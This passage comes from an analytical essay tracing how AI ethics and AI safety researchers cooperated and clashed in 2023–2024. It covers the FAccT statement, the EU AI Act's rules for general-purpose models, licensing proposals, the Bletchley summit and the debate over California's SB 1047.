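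These three percentages fit together exactly if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. But 51% of the authors in the network have worked on both subjects, and Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left them out of the calculation or to have sorted them into camps. If these authors were left out, the 83.1% describes only specialists who had never worked on the other subject and who, unsurprisingly, mostly write with one another.

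The evidence that a few people hold the fields together is weaker than it seems. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the safety and ethics camps. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from having a few very prolific authors, as academic fields usually do. Distance is better evidence of a gap between the camps, though the gap is modest. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels made no difference.

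Co-authorship gives some evidence of how easily two groups could form a political alliance, because people who have never worked together have fewer acquaintances in common and less trust to draw on when a bill comes up at short notice. But it can't show that anyone refused an alliance. Researchers write with colleagues who share their methods and their department, so a machine learning specialist may never meet a sociologist of work, whatever either thinks of longtermism. Roytburg and Miller also report a single figure for the whole period, so readers can't tell from it whether the camps were already divided before the quarrel over the pause letter.

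Most of the refusal took place outside Roytburg and Miller's data, which covered only conference papers. Haven made her argument in a statement to senators, Gebru and Hanna made theirs in a podcast, and the TESCREAL paper appeared in a journal. Cooperation can also go uncounted, because people can sign an open letter together without ever having written a paper together. Bristow and colleagues' list of collaborations that cross the divide includes open letters that call for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes and for legal protection of independent AI evaluators.

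## The first shared demands in 2023: the FAccT statement, the EU AI Act and licensing

AI ethics and AI safety researchers signed the same documents as early as 2023, the year Andreessen and others took up the distraction argument. The organisations they worked for were slower to sign documents together.

### A statement almost anyone could sign

FAccT met in Chicago in June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The conference's executive committee and members of its research community published a "Statement on AI Harms and Policy". VentureBeat counted more than 150 signatories during the meeting, and the list later passed 250.

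The FAccT statement is one paragraph long and does not mention extinction or distraction. The signatories welcome "the growing calls" for AI that protects the public interest and fundamental rights. They point out that they anticipated many harms in their research, from algorithms that deny people life-saving health care to language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They add that their research also shows how to design, audit or resist AI systems, and they ask policymakers to build on it and make full use of existing tools.

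Gebru signed, as did Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies how outsiders can audit AI systems. Janet Haven and Sarah Myers West, the managing director of AI Now, signed too. So did several people who work on extreme risks. Andrew Critch and David Krueger research the loss of human control over AI, and Roman Yampolskiy doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Haydn Belfield study catastrophic risk at Cambridge. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on the governance of advanced AI, also signed.

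The wording let each of them interpret the paragraph differently. It refers to harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", which covers both a crude formula for allocating welfare and a frontier model (one of the most capable and expensive general-purpose models of its time). Yampolskiy and Gebru could both sign without changing their minds about his fears. Readers could also interpret "growing calls" as either including or excluding the pause letter.

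The FAccT signatories committed to very little. They named no bill, regulator or deadline and didn't specify which tools they had in mind, so two of them could still oppose each other on every AI bill in Congress. They signed as individuals, with their employers listed only for identification.

They did take one substantive position, that governments already know enough to act. Ethics researchers could take it more easily because they had years of audits and case studies to draw on. Safety researchers usually say that nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems, so they conceded slightly more by agreeing.

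Bender, Hanna and Whittaker are not on the published list of signatories, and neither is Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Their absence is weak evidence of their views, since people miss open letters for many reasons. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, signed the letter. On Twitter, she also made a point that the 250 signatories had not made together, quoting a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study whose members agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

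### The EU AI Act: developers or deployers

The European Union was writing a law at the time, so anyone who wanted to influence it had to be more specific. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and imposed documentation and other duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. General-purpose AI, which people can adapt to many tasks, has no fixed use, so the draft gave its developers almost no duties.

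If a bank had built a credit-scoring tool on a large language model, the draft AI Act would have made the bank responsible for the tool, even though it couldn't inspect the model's training data or undo what the model had learned from it. The company that chose the data would have had little responsibility.

In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed giving developers some duties but left the details to the Commission. A developer would be exempt if it ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

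In April 2023, within weeks of rejecting the pause letter, Gebru helped write a brief against both the original exemption and the new one. Kak and West of AI Now led the work with Gebru and Hanna of DAIR, Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla and two other researchers, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. The brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Kak, West, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), made five recommendations.

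1. Lawmakers should define general-purpose AI broadly. A definition limited to chatbots and image generators would miss duller systems, such as a statistical model that a hospital or a benefits office could adapt.
2. They should recognise that some risks are in the model itself. A model can produce hate speech, or reproduce phone numbers and medical documents from its training data, whatever a customer builds on it.
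3. They should regulate the whole product cycle, starting with data collection, because the developer makes choices there that nobody downstream can see or reverse.
4. They should not let developers shed responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The authors compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely tell people how companies use their data.
5. They should avoid narrow tests that companies could treat as a "superficial checkbox exercise". Facial recognition can score well on a benchmark overall and still do much worse on racial minorities.

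Safety researchers could agree with a document that discussed only present harms because of its second and third recommendations. An ethicist who wants to remove prejudice from training data and a safety researcher who wants to test whether a model can help with weapons both need access to the model before its release. A law that applied only to deployers would have taken effect too late to help either of them.

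Many safety researchers signed. Hendrycks did so a month before his organisation published the extinction statement. Krueger, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Belfield also signed, along with Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, several staff of The Future Society, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. So did Häggström, who complained a year later about ethicists' hostility to his field. Signatories on the ethics side included Haven, Whittaker, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

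Nine institutions also signed the brief, including AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society, the Mozilla Foundation and the German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Researchers from both AI ethics and AI safety signed it, but none of the nine institutions was a safety organisation. Nobody from the Future of Life Institute signed.

Its organisers had not dropped the distraction argument either. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the foundation's president, Mark Surman, credited Gebru with the point that regulation should come before "being distracted by hype". He used the argument to support binding duties on the makers of ChatGPT, two months before Andreessen used it against new laws.

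### What the safety groups asked for

As the final negotiations began, Brakel and Uuk (2023) of the Future of Life Institute repeated two of the April recommendations almost exactly in *AI Act Trilogue*. They wanted a broad definition of general-purpose AI, and they wanted to stop developers from escaping their duties by declaring high-risk uses off limits. They gave reasons from both fields, citing bias against marginalised communities and then chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

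Some of their demands went further than the brief. They wanted an outside body to assess each general-purpose system before it reached the market, because they didn't trust companies to police themselves. They wanted a new EU agency to coordinate enforcement. They also wanted developers to run "know-your-customer" checks, as banks do, and cut off customers who used a model dangerously. An ethicist might have hesitated over the last proposal, since it would give the largest AI companies more power over everyone who builds on their models.

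The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers of duties that varied with the risk. More than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have the lightest duties, about 14 providers of general-purpose models would have more, and about ten providers of cutting-edge models would have the full set. Nobody could measure a model's generality directly, so the organisation proposed to estimate it from the amount of computation used in training, which companies know in advance because it is a major cost. *AI Act Trilogue*, by RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, also proposed a separate class of frontier models, defined at first by computation.

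Ethics groups wanted different additions to the Act. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023) reported recommendations from a workshop of academics and campaigners in Amsterdam that July. They too wanted to delete the disclaimer exemption, but they also wanted developers and deployers to assess the effects of every general-purpose system on fundamental rights, workers and the environment, and to publish the results. People affected by a system would gain rights to an explanation, to speak to a human, to object and to seek a remedy from any company in the supply chain. ENAR's *The EU AI Act Must Limit Surveillance* records that, as negotiations began, 150 civil society groups were campaigning mainly on other parts of the Act, above all surveillance by police and migration authorities.

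The two sides agreed that developers should have duties but disagreed about where to direct the extra scrutiny those duties would bring. Tiers based on computation concentrate inspectors on perhaps ten companies. That makes sense to someone who fears a catastrophe from the most capable model, but it is less helpful to someone refused a loan because of an old model that uses little computation.

### The revolt of November 2023

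By the autumn, the European Parliament and the Spanish government, which was negotiating for the Council, supported a tiered approach in which the most powerful models would undergo adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards. On 10 November the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italry rejected stricter rules for foundation models. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, attributes their resistance to pressure from two developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

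In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first for breaking the codes. They argued that the inherent risks lay in applications of AI and not in the technology. iTnews Asia's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* quotes Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, who said Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

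The April brief had already rejected a focus on applications, even though most of the familiar cases in AI ethics, such as wrongful arrests and biased hiring, arise when somebody applies a system. If a model carries the prejudice of its training data, every hospital and employer that uses it inherits the problem, and none of them can fix it at the source.

The governments also took an idea from AI ethics. They wanted developers to publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Raji, Gebru and other researchers had introduced these in 2019. In April, Kak and colleagues had recommended them as one step in a broader evaluation, to accompany binding duties, but the three governments offered them in place of such duties. The governments kept a modest idea from the researchers' work and left out the law that would have given it force,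 much as had happened with the distraction argument.

Organisations from both fields objected, mostly in separate statements. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* answered that companies ignore voluntary codes when it suits them, citing X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's code on disinformation. It added that model cards were already common and relied on the developer's own word. It also argued that biased training data will produce discrimination "irrespective of what product developers do", a point that would have fit in the April brief.

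Amnesty International's *EU: France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* (2023) told the same three governments to stop delaying the Act, but stressed facial recognition and the use of AI by police and migration authorities. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, describes two more interventions from the same week. Atomium, a European science and media organisation, warned the three countries' leaders, Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, that self-regulating companies might put profit before public safety. Control AI, a safety campaign, published a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than 80% of them wanted the companies that create AI models to be liable for damage.

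Bareis, a social scientist, supported strict rules for foundation models without giving up his scepticism of AI hype. He thought none of Big Tech's inventions deserved to be called a social revolution, and he accused the industry of using talk of disruption to pressure regulators. He wanted strict rules because he thought the governments' proposal would move the costs from a few rich developers to thousands of small firms and public agencies.

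### What the final law required

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties for developers, and these took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can update the criteria, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

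The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk addressed concerns from both fields. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer of a very large model therefore has to consider discrimination as well as weapons.

| Issue | What ethics groups wanted | What safety groups wanted | Final Act |
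|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' responsibility | Duties throughout the product cycle, with no escape by disclaimer | The same | Duties for all providers of general-purpose models |
| Scope | Broad coverage, including unglamorous systems | Broad coverage, with stricter tiers for the most capable models | Basic duties for all, and more above a threshold of computation |
| Checks on the model | Published impact assessments, independent audits, data access for researchers | Assessment by an outside body before release | Developers of the largest models evaluate them and report to the Commission |
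| Downstream | Rights for affected people against any company in the chain | Checks by developers on their customers | Neither, in the rules for general-purpose models |

The tiers look like a success for the safety groups, and the training summaries come close to what Gebru and Bender had demanded in their reply to the pause letter. But neither the safety groups nor the ethics researchers got the outside scrutiny they wanted. Article 55 of the Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Kak and colleagues had already cautioned, in the April brief's fifth warning, that no stable state of the art existed for the full range of harms.

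It is hard to say how much the groups contributed to this result. Parliament had favoured duties for developers since June, before most of the position papers appeared, and the three governments had to compromise with it to get any law at all. On the AI Act, researchers produced a joint document at the start, but the groups otherwise acted in parallel. The Future of Life Institute and AlgorithmWatch argued in separate papers for closing the same loophole.

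### Licences and the "false choice"

In the United States, the youth movement Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, went further and signed a demand together. They made it in a letter to Schumer and seven other members of Congress on 25 October 2023. Encode, which had nearly 900 young members around the world, had been working on present harms, and it sponsored a California safety bill the following year.

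In their 2023 letter *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute told lawmakers to reject "the false choice" between today's documented harms and possible future catastrophes. They also wrote that AI governance is "not zero-sum", which denies the distraction argument's premise that attention is limited.

They proposed that one federal body handle both. It would license general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for bias, discrimination and manipulation, and also for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers could not release an advanced system until they had shown that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The letter supported a similar plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal,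 a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican.

The letter is right that one procedure can serve both purposes, but "not zero-sum" is an overstatement, because the licensing office would still have to divide its staff between the two sets of tests. The letter also compares the new agency to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is an odd model for a licensing agency because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need its approval to sell them.

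West had a more basic objection to licences, which Sam Altman and others had proposed at a Senate hearing in May 2023. She told The Verge after the hearing that she was suspicious of the idea. In remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduced, she predicted that companies would get a licence, say they knew the harms, and carry on as before without "any real liability when these systems go wrong". She called this a "superficial checkbox exercise", a phrase she and Kak had used about narrow tests in their April brief. She also accused industry figures of pushing accountability into the future by talking about AGI.

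West was responding to Altman's proposal, not Encode's, which was stricter on paper. Encode and the Future of Life Institute wanted evaluators who were independent of the companies and would also test for present harms, so a licence on their terms would not have let anyone postpone accountability until AGI arrived. But they didn't mention liability in their letter. If a licensed hiring tool rejected qualified Black applicants, it was unclear whether those applicants could sue, or whether the company could cite its licence as a defence. A legislature could fix this by stating that a licence is no defence in court.

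Her doubt about the tests is harder to answer. A regulator can refuse a licence only if there is some agreement on what counts as failing, and in 2023 there was none for "ethical" or "fair", let alone for loss of control. Under pressure to decide, a regulator would probably test whatever it could measure, and companies would train their models to pass.

Andreessen opposed licences too, because he expected large companies to use them to keep out competitors. West feared that those companies would use them to avoid blame. Both suspicions can be correct, since a licence may be expensive enough to deter a start-up and still too weak to restrain OpenAI. But a senator who heard only that critics of Big Tech disliked licences could easily have mistaken West for an opponent of regulation, when she wanted more of it.

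### The UK summit

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023). In a passage that UNI Global Union quotes, they objected to speculation about "remote 'existential risks'" from systems built by the same corporations that were trying to shape the rules.

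Some of the few civil society participants admitted to the summit issued a milder statement on its first day. The version published by the AI Now Institute acknowledged that potential harms from frontier models may have prompted the summit, and asked governments to address "the full range of risks", including those already affecting the public. The participants wanted enforcement of existing laws, independent testing at every stage of development, legal liability, and regulators with the power to impose sanctions, and they wrote that companies must not assess their own work.

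They called action on current harms "critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones. Haven made a similar appeal to the Senate a month later. A safety researcher could accept this argument for addressing present harms first without accepting that the later risks are imaginary. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) introduced the same text more sharply, as a call to regulate established harms "instead of narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models". The text that people signed did not include those words.

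Seven organisations and five individuals signed the statement. Most came from the ethics side, including AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Nelson and Raji. The only safety group was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which signed as an organisation, whereas in April Whittlestone had been the only person from the Centre to sign.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed participants, includes the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center, but none of them signed. They may have disliked the order of priorities, or nobody may have asked them to sign. The Mozilla Foundation, which had helped lead the April brief, also attended and didn't sign, so a missing name is poor evidence of disagreement. DAIR, Data & Society and AlgorithmWatch, which had signed the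 brief as institutions, were not on the list and had no chance to sign.

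## California's SB 1047 in 2024: the borrowed argument used against a bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have made the developers of the most expensive AI models test whether those models could cause a catastrophe. The California Legislature passed the bill, SB 1047, on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In the final weeks a senior Democrat in Congress opposed it, partly because it ignored discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI ethics researchers had spent years documenting. Yet one of the bill's three sponsors, the youth movement Encode Justice, was campaigning against deepfakes itself. (In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which means that they help to shape it and campaign for it.)

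### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold was ten times the one in the EU AI Act. When an Assembly committee analysed the bill in June, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computation needed to qualify.

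The developer's duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as one of four things:

1. mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
3. casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
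4. other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

A harm didn't count if the model had merely supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and publish a safety protocol describing their tests. Before release, they would have had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent danger to the public, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost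 of the computation used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

SB 1047's rules would not have applied to a hiring tool that turned away thousands of qualified Black applicants, even if a covered model powered it. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models was to approve the regulations. The bill reserved seats for specialists in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and for people from industry and the open-source community, but none for specialists in civil rights.

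### Lofgren's letters

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose in Congress, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. On 7 August she wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her examples were misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and workforce displacement, most of which AI ethicists had been warning about since "Stochastic Parrots" or earlier.

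She added that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and cited a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and others. Kapoor had signed the April 2023 brief that asked the EU to put more duties on developers. Her description of the evidence was fair in 2024, but AI systems have since become able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which is one of the routes to critical harm that the bill covered.

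Lofgren said that she firmly supported rules against demonstrable risks, and she liked the bill's protections for whistleblowers, so she was not an accelerationist. But she asked the legislature to set SB 1047 aside for further study, and she proposed nothing about the five harms on her list. She repeated the researchers' complaint about priorities but did not call for the binding rules they had wanted.

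The complaint takes up one paragraph of Lofgren's three-page letter. Elsewhere in the letter she argued that nobody yet had reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, and that companies might leave California. Within two days the California Chamber of Commerce, one of the business groups fighting SB 1047, had reprinted the complaint in an article on opposition to the bill (CalChamber, 2024). The reprint is closer to co-optation than Lofgren's letter is, because a lobby for employers was circulating a list of harms that employers help to cause.

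On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* calls this a rare move into state politics. The Assembly then amended the bill heavily, but Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, who represented Palo Alto, were not satisfied. On 19 August they wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, complaining that SB 1047 dealt with speculative misuse when criminals were already using AI for scams and nonconsensual pornography (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

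In their letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo cited AI ethics researchers by name. They wrote in a footnote that Emily Bender's October 2023 testimony to Lofgren's committee "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047". They cited a paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe as evidence that AI safety researchers disagree about the scope and definitions of their field. To support the claim that openness is critical to safety, they cited an open letter that Mozilla organised in 2023.

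Of all the uses of the distraction argument against regulation, this one can be traced most clearly to a researcher. Bender had called talk of existential risk a distraction, so the citation was fair on that point. But she had testified four months before Wiener introduced the bill, and had told the committee that an effective law would make a person or company accountable for every output of an AI system. Lofgren objected to SB 1047 partly because it held a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused the model. Raji and Dobbe's paper dates from 2020, so it also predates the bill, and neither footnote shows what Bender or Raji thought of it.

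Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that California should leave the subject to Congress. They said they had often defended the state's laws, such as those on privacy, against being overridden by federal law, but they thought the federal interest was too great in this case. Congress had not passed a comparable law on AI for California to defer to.

Accelerationists used a harsher version of the argument. A post in the newsletter From the New World attributed the bill to "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and paid the salaries at the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who sympathised with the bill, wrote in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) that Andreessen's firm a16z ran the most intense campaign against it. He reports that a16z described the bill as a threat to "little tech" and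 said developers would have to certify that nobody could use their models to cause harm. The draft at the time required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) also found that opponents had misstated the required level of confidence, the shutdown rule and the range of developers covered.

### Was it a bill about extinction?

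Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that she had the wrong risks in mind. He wrote that, whatever people thought of *Terminator* scenarios, his bill was about dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banks, which would be "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". Two leaders from the bill's sponsors told Lovely the same. The bill's text supports their account, since it covers harms causing $500 million of damage, which is far less than human extinction.

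Lofgren had reason to connect SB 1047 with existential risk, however. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), recounts the pause letter and the extinction statement, and says existential risks make regulation especially urgent. It recommends the bill as a framework for overseeing systems that might escape control and cause extinction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported SB 1047 and had sources in the campaign, also described the bill's purpose as reducing the risk of "existential catastrophes". Some of the people behind SB 1047 were plainly worried about extinction, but the duties in their bill applied to much smaller disasters. Lofgren criticised the worry, when the more relevant question was whether a developer should have to check for the risk of a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

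Lovely turned the distraction argument against the bill's opponents, accusing them of steering the conversation towards existential risk to distract people from the bill's specific provisions, which were popular. He also noted that Lofgren had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capitalists, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Those facts are a reason to read her letters carefully, but they don't show that she wrote them for her donors. The same caution applies to Gebru's charge that executives promote extinction stories for gain.

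### Whether the bill crowded anything out

Wiener's second answer to Lofgren bears on the distraction argument as a whole. He said that Congress often packs many measures into one large bill, whereas California's legislature considers them one at a time, so nobody expected SB 1047 to deal with every problem. Legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that session, and about 30 were still under consideration. Wiener listed nine that he supported.

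Eight of the nine bills Wiener listed dealt with synthetic media or with telling people that they were seeing it. Their subjects included sexual deepfakes, digital replicas of dead performers, deceptive election advertisements and watermarks. The ninth, AB 2930, would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess those tools, including the makeup of their data. None of the bills concerned the environment or lost jobs, the last two harms on Lofgren's list. Wiener had therefore answered her well on deepfakes and misinformation but thinly on discrimination. He also pointed out that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed some or all of these bills too.

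Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* reports that, by his own count, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills from that session. That makes it hard to argue that SB 1047, a bill on catastrophes that did not become law, took up the attention the legislature needed for present harms. Alexander suspects that it instead helped some of the other bills, because Newsom signed them to look tough on AI after the veto. This is a guess about motive, but a governor who wants credit for regulating AI and has just refused the most prominent bill has a reason to sign the rest. The count doesn't show whether a stronger bill on discrimination would have got further if lobbyists and reporters had spent less of the summer on SB 1047.

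Encode Justice rejected Lofgren's choice between risks altogether. Sunny Gandhi replied to the House Democrats on its behalf in *Setting the Record Straight*. He conceded that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation and agreed that California needed laws on both. But he called the opposition between short-term and long-term risk a "false dichotomy" and asked for a "both/and" approach. Encode had similarly written to Congress about a "false choice" the year before. Gandhi thought the House Democrats were clearly echoing industry's arguments, whether or not they intended to.

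### The open-source objection

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected to SB 1047 on 8 August in a joint letter with EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download. People in AI ethics had reasons to take all three seriously. Mozilla's Maximilian Gahntz had helped write the April 2023 brief with Gebru, Hanna and AI Now, and Margaret Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face.

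Mozilla (2024) published the letter, in which the three organisations support strong regulation and say they appreciate Wiener's willingness to listen. They first argue that outsiders should be able to examine AI systems, which AI ethicists have wanted for years. Anyone can download an open model and test it for bias or dangerous abilities, whereas the company behind a closed model decides who may examine it. They add that open models let universities, small firms and scientists do work they could not otherwise afford. If the law made releasing open models too risky, everyone would depend on the few companies that can afford to train and defend their own.

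The letter also argues that the bill gave developers duties they could not fulfil. The maker of a word processor cannot promise that no customer will use it to write a ransom note. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a similar position, and would have to intrude on users' privacy to control what they did with the model.

SB 1047 was especially difficult for developers of open models because they remained responsible for a covered model after somebody else fine-tuned it, provided the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Assembly committee, which backed the bill, compared the amount of data needed to train a model with the amount needed to alter it. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee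 put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The committee admitted it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning on the scale the bill allowed.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to answer for releasing a model even if a stranger had cheaply stripped out its safeguards. A company with a closed model could meet the same duty by blocking requests and closing accounts. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it can't take them back or see what people do with them, so a cautious lawyer would advise it never to publish them. The bill formally treated open and closed models alike, but it would have favoured closed ones.

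Supporters had a good answer to the concern that the bill would burden small developers. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the state agency that could adjust the computing threshold could not lower that figure. A start-up that built on someone else's open model would have had no duties unless it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. The final amendments met other complaints. They replaced "reasonable assurance", which the three organisations had found vague, with "reasonable care", and the shutdown rule covered only models that the developer still controlled.

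Mozilla welcomed many of these changes but asked Newsom, after the bill had passed, to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks". It warned that AI was becoming closed and concentrated in a few large companies, as it had feared the internet might, and that SB 1047 would make this worse. It also objected that the Board of Frontier Models would oversee the thresholds but wouldn't be legally required to revise them as AI proved safe. This was only partly right. The final bill required the agency to update the thresholds every year and to aim them at models that posed a significant risk, though it didn't require them to rise.

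Supporters could reply that cheap fine-tuning was the best argument for the bill. If a stranger can fine-tune an open model in an afternoon to give advice on weapons, its developer ought to find that out before release, because the model can't be recalled afterward. The strength of that reply depends on how soon an open model could do such damage. Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that recommended monitoring open models but not yet restricting them. Someone who accepted that assessment could reasonably think that SB 1047 would certainly hinder research in order to prevent a harm that might never occur.

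In Brussels, Mozilla's foundation had demanded that developers bear responsibility for general-purpose models, but in Sacramento it wanted responsibility spread more widely. The two positions are compatible if the difference lies in what a developer can control. A developer can be held responsible for prejudice in its training data because it chooses that data, but it has no control over what a criminal does with a downloaded copy of the model.

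Mozilla's phrase "concrete AI risks" is nonetheless close to Lofgren's complaint, and elsewhere Mozilla called the harms SB 1047 addressed "as of now theoretical". It didn't say which concrete risks it meant or name a bill that Newsom should sign instead. Meta, which had its own Llama models to protect, also used the open-source argument. A governor looking for reasons to veto the bill could cite Mozilla, which had fought large technology companies for 25 years, instead of Meta.

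### What each partner gained

The Center for AI Safety's political arm, the Action Fund, jointly sponsored SB 1047 with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with who benefits from the economy. Accountable Tech, which had campaigned against Andreessen's influence in the Senate forums, ran its own campaign alongside them.

| Organisation | What it wanted | What SB 1047 offered | What was missing |
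|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Protection against catastrophes from frontier models | Tests, audits, shutdown plans and incident reports | Any approval by the state before release |
| Economic Security California Action | Public access to AI and less power for large companies | CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Money to build it |
| Encode Justice | Rules on both present and future harms | Binding duties on developers to test for catastrophic harm | Tests for bias or discrimination |
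| Accountable Tech | An end to self-regulation | Outside auditors and lawsuits by the attorney general | Rules on the harms it had campaigned on |

Economic Security California Action came up with the idea for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing service on which universities, start-ups and community groups could train large models without asking investors or technology companies for computing power. Wiener told the Assembly that this would help align AI with the needs of Californian communities. Alexander, who relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, says on his blog Astral Codex Ten that somebody made a deal to combine the organization's wish list with the safety groups' in one bill.

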